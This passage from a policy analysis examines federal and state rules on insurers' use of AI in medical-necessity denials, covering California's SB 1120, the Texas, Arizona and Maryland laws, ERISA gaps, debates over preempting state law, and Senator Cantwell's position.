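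The House passed an earlier version of the bill by voice vote in 2022. It stalled in the Senate after the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost about $16 billion over ten years, mainly because patients would receive more care. In 2024 CMS adopted many of the same requirements by regulation. After that, the bill would mostly write existing rules into law, which lowered both its estimated cost and its value to patients.

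Sponsors from both parties reintroduced the bill in May 2025. Neither chamber appears to have passed it in 2026, and it will expire when this Congress ends in January. The bill would do more about delays than about AI. It would give outsiders better figures on denials but would not require clinicians to spend more time on each file or to decide before seeing the software's recommendation. Answering faster could lead plans to rely more on automation, though mostly for approvals.

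Other members of Congress want to regulate the software directly. Lawmakers returned from summer recess with several AI proposals, including one on health insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Returns With Sweeping AI Bills Targeting Superintelligence, Health Insurance* (2026).

### What states require

Outside Medicare, the most detailed rules on insurers' AI come from the states. California provided the model with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It covers state-regulated health plans and insurers, along with contractors that review requests on their behalf, so a plan can't avoid the law by outsourcing reviews.

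Under the California law, software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Cutting a three-week stay to seven days counts as modifying care, even if the plan calls it an approval. "Delay" could cover software that keeps sending a request back for more records. The law does not restrict automatic approvals.

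The software also cannot base its output only on data about groups of patients, and it must not discriminate. KFF notes that companies must periodically assess and revise their tools to make them as accurate and reliable as possible. Their written policies must describe how they use and oversee the software, but a denial letter does not have to mention AI. The Department of Managed Health Care enforces the law against health plans, and the Department of Insurance enforces it against insurers. Both departments can inspect the tools.

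Texas went further in 2025. Its law applies to utilization review agents, the companies and insurers' departments that judge medical necessity. DHInsights reports that these agents may not use an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". The insurance commissioner may inspect their systems at any time. Plans can still use AI for administrative support and fraud detection.

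The word "partly" could forbid a very common arrangement. Suppose software recommends seven days of rehabilitation and a physician agrees. A plan would argue that the physician made the decision, but a strict regulator could answer that the software made part of it. The dispute would be hard to settle without knowing what the physician read. Under the strict reading, Texas plans would have to withhold the recommendation from the physician or stop generating one, which would do much to prevent automation bias.

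Maryland's law, also from 2025, resembles California's but requires companies to give the regulator more documentation. They must submit written policies on how their AI tools contribute to decisions and who oversees them, and must regularly review the tools' performance, according to DHInsights. KFF adds that companies cannot use patients' data for unrelated purposes. The Maryland Insurance Administration enforces these rules.

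Arizona took a different approach in a 2025 law whose requirements began in July 2026. An insurer's medical director must individually review every denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Because the rule covers any source, it applies whether or not an insurer's software counts as AI, and Cigna's argument that PxDx is not an "algorithm" would not exempt the company.

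The laws differ most on disclosure. Utah requires companies that use AI in utilization review to disclose this to the public, the state insurance department, the providers in their network and every enrollee, according to KFF. California requires much less, but even in Utah the hip patient would not learn from a general notice what the software recommended in her case. None of these states sets a minimum review time. A physician who approved a batch of denials without opening the files would probably violate California's or Arizona's rule, but a regulator would need the computer logs to prove it.

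KFF names seven states that had enacted laws on AI in coverage reviews by late April 2026: Alabama, California, Illinois, Maryland, Texas, Utah and Washington. Arizona and Nebraska bring the total to at least nine. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) reports that legislatures were still shifting from broad AI laws to coverage decisions in July, so the number in December is probably higher.

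By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The bulletin covers every kind of state-regulated insurance and reminds insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with existing law. It also tells them to adopt written policies on AI and notes that regulators may ask how they and their vendors test and audit their systems. The bulletin is useful, but it does not forbid insurers to let software deny care, so it would be a mistake to count those 25 states as having banned AI denials.

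### Where state authority ends

State insurance laws do not apply to traditional Medicare, because the federal government runs it and the Constitution gives federal law priority over state law. The WISeR contractors act for CMS, so they follow its instructions rather than a state insurance commissioner's. Arizona, Texas and Washington, which are all in the pilot, have laws on insurers' reviews. Texas law would forbid Cohere Health to let software make any part of a denial if it reviewed an injection for a Texas insurer, but when it reviews the same injection for WISeR, it has to satisfy only CMS.

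Washington's law requires companies to apply AI tools "fairly and equitably", as KFF notes, but the state could not use it to discipline Virtix. That limit helps explain why Cantwell is seeking a federal remedy.

States have little more power over Medicare Advantage. Federal law overrides all state rules for these plans except those on licensing and solvency (a company's ability to pay its bills). A California patient in a Medicare Advantage plan therefore relies on CMS's rules rather than on Senate Bill 1120. For the same reason, the judge in the nH Predict suit dismissed most of the patients' state-law claims in February 2025, so the case now depends on UnitedHealth's contracts.

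States can regulate the insurance that some employers buy for their workers. Other employers, like Kraft Heinz, fund their own plans and hire an insurer only to run them. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 federal law, shields self-funded private plans from most state insurance rules. KFF says that most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, and that ERISA would probably also preempt state AI laws on claims review for these plans. States may be able to regulate some of the outside companies that serve self-funded plans, and courts are still deciding how far that power extends in disputes over pharmacy benefits.

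A worker may not know which kind of plan she has, since the same insurer's name can be on the card in both cases. Two women in Los Angeles with the same injury could carry cards from the same company and have their care reviewed by the same software, yet Senate Bill 1120 might protect only one of them.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims. If a patient appeals a denial that involves medical judgment, the plan must consult a health professional who took no part in the first decision. But KFF points out that the Department of Labor has never explained what "full and fair" means when software helps decide. Employers must also act in their workers' interest and monitor their vendors, though workers who have sued employers over how they manage health plans have so far not succeeded. Most people with private coverage can take a final denial to an independent reviewer.

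ERISA does not cover governments' plans for their own employees, so states can set the terms of those plans. In September 2026, Connecticut announced rules for insurers' use of AI in its state employee plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). A state can set such rules as a customer even where it could not regulate private employers.

| Coverage | Who must review a medical denial | Rules specific to AI | Whether state AI laws apply |
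|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare under WISeR | A clinician, before a request is denied | CMS's instructions for the pilot | No |
| Medicare Advantage | A professional with relevant expertise | CMS's 2023 rule and 2024 memo | Almost never |
| Medicaid managed care | A person with appropriate expertise | None in federal rules, though state contracts can add them | Partly, often through contracts |
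| Individual insurance and insured employer plans | Depends on the state | State law, where there is one | Yes |
| Self-funded private employer plans | A health professional, on appeal | None | Mostly not |

### What Cantwell's principles would add

If Congress enacted the framework's passage on consequential decisions, the effect would differ across the types of coverage in this table. Patients in self-funded plans would gain the most, because no AI rule covers those plans now and a federal law could require a qualified person to review the first denial, not just the appeal. Patients with state-regulated insurance would also gain if their state has no such law.

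A requirement that a person review each Medicare Advantage denial would duplicate an existing CMS rule. Requiring that review to be "meaningful" would add something new if Congress defined the word by the reviewer's time, information and authority. A transparency requirement could also go beyond current rules, under which the hip patient's plan must explain its denial but does not have to disclose the software's part in it. Even putting the existing rules into a statute would have some value, because CMS could no longer withdraw them on its own.

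The same is true of WISeR, where CMS can revise the documents that promise a clinician's review. Those documents are also inconsistent about whether a clinician must examine every denial of a claim after treatment, which a statute could settle. None of this would change how contractors earn money, because the fifth principle concerns oversight rather than payment.

In California, a federal law would duplicate much of Senate Bill 1120, which already requires a human decision, fair treatment and tools that regulators can inspect. A federal rule might add a notice to the individual patient. But if its definitions differed from the state's, a plan might have to keep two sets of records to show that the same physician had done the same job.

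The framework's other principles would mostly add duties for AI developers that no health insurance rule now imposes. If an insurer's tool overlooks physical therapy notes, a commissioner whose state rules allow inspection of the tool is more likely to find the problem than someone auditing a frontier model. KFF mentions a proposal to combine the two approaches by having the Food and Drug Administration evaluate health plans' coverage algorithms before use, as it does with AI in medical devices. This evaluation would test for errors like the overlooked notes, but the agency would have to judge coverage rules as well as medicine, and plans often revise their criteria.

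Congress could also fill the largest gap directly by amending ERISA, as Patrick and Adamala ask, so that disclosure, clinician accountability and independent audits apply to every coverage decision that AI influences. This would reach self-funded plans much more reliably than a general AI law that left courts to decide how it relates to ERISA. In the Senate, however, ERISA falls mainly under the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, to which their memo is addressed, rather than Commerce. Cantwell would need support from HELP as well as the Finance Committee.

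Agencies could do part of the work sooner. The Department of Labor could state in guidance that denying claims in bulk without reviewing each patient's file is not a "full and fair" review, and CMS could ask Medicare Advantage plans for override rates. But the current administration is moving to loosen requirements in at least one related area. KFF describes a proposed regulation that would drop some federal requirements for health software developers, including requirements to disclose the sources of AI data.

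### The argument over a state patchwork

The White House wants Congress to replace many state AI laws with a single national standard. In November 2025, Trump called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In December, he issued an executive order directing agencies to act against state AI laws, and in January the Department of Justice set up a task force to challenge them in court.

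Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said at a hearing that Cruz chaired in September 2025 that differing state laws are "anti-innovation" and favor large technology companies, which can afford to comply with all of them (Roll Call, 2025). Cruz also objects to the patchwork of state laws, and Londono argues from experience with other digital technologies that a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

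State insurance laws do differ. Illinois forbids insurers to use an automated process as the sole basis for a medical denial, while Texas forbids them to use one even as part of the basis. Software that recommends a denial for a physician to confirm may therefore be legal in Illinois but illegal in Texas. A small vendor would have to pay lawyers to find out, and might need two versions of its product.

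However, the argument is weaker for insurance than for frontier models. A developer releases the same model everywhere at once, so 50 safety standards could be unworkable. Insurers already obtain a license in each state and follow its rules on benefits, networks and appeals. They could also adopt the strictest approach nationwide by having a clinician independently decide every denial, and they have already pledged review by a medical professional. The strictest of these laws comes from Cruz's own state, where both parties supported it.

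State officials object mainly to losing power before Congress has set rules to replace theirs. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Virginia Democrat, led a group of state lawmakers who opposed the 2025 moratorium, writing that Congress should not control every aspect of state AI policy after having "fallen down on the job" (Privacy Daily (2025)). The criticism is fair for coverage decisions, because states had passed laws on insurers' use of AI while federal law still had nothing specific for employer plans.

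Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept preemption only if the federal government first adopted a strong framework for frontier AI. That framework could then displace state rules on the same subject, such as catastrophic-risk testing. Other state laws and the right to sue would survive, and companies would not gain immunity by complying with the federal rules. The last condition would matter to patients because, without it, a vendor sued over a wrongful denial might argue that its model had passed a federal audit.

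### What preemption would do to insurance laws

Much depends on which state laws Congress displaces. The moratorium that Republicans proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, in wording quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee. Senate Bill 1120 is such a law, so the moratorium could well have blocked its enforcement.

Recent House proposals are narrower. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The California and Texas laws govern an insurer's use of AI rather than a developer's work, so they would probably survive. A dispute could still arise if an insurer trained its own model and a state told it which data to use. *Senate AI bill would let Washington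 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a broader-sounding override of state AI laws in September.

The White House's recommendations to Congress fall somewhere between these. They would preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep states' general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers, and they contain nothing specific to health insurance, according to KFF. A state could still punish an insurer for deceiving its members. It is less clear whether the state could keep a special rule for AI in medical reviews, since the administration could regard that rule as either consumer protection or another cumbersome AI law.

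Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally does not override state regulation of the business of insurance unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. A general AI law that did not mention insurers might therefore leave Senate Bill 1120 in force. But Congress could write the law to override state insurance rules, and companies would probably ask a court to decide whether rules on medical reviews count as regulating the business of insurance.

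State laws remain in force for now because an executive order cannot repeal them, but it can discourage new ones. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that threats to withhold federal broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back this year, although the number of state AI bills kept rising nationally. Companies can also challenge state laws in court, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care*. As enacted in 2024, that act covered consequential decisions in areas such as jobs, lending, insurance and health care, which makes it the nearest state counterpart to Cantwell's fifth principle.

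### Where Cantwell stands

The framework appears to take no position on preemption. None of its six headings mentions state law, and Roll Call gives Cruz's view but none from Cantwell. The call for federal standards doesn't settle the question, because Congress can either let states exceed such standards or bar them from doing so.

In May 2025, Senator Cantwell called the House's moratorium on state AI laws "probably too broad" and said that Congress should set national standards without blocking all state activity, according to Privacy Daily. She then cosponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium, which passed 99 to 1. After the vote, she said, "We can't just run over good state consumer protection laws" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). When the White House sent its recommendations to Congress in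 March 2026, she said she was committed to developing a federal standard but did not endorse the administration's provisions (AI & Tech Brief, *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026).

These statements fit a compromise in which federal rules would replace state ones for frontier testing but set only a minimum for decisions about jobs, credit and health care. Health insurance already has a precedent in the Affordable Care Act, which set minimum federal standards for appeals in private plans, while states can require more of the insurers they regulate. Under that model, patients in self-funded plans would get a protection they now lack, and Texas could keep its stricter law.

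A negotiator could ask Cantwell to give up state laws on insurers' AI in exchange for mandatory audits of frontier models. She has not proposed this, and the examples she gave after the 99 to 1 vote were robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles rather than insurance. The trade would be bad for patients in California or Texas unless the bill also included a federal rule on coverage decisions at least as strong as the state rule they would lose.
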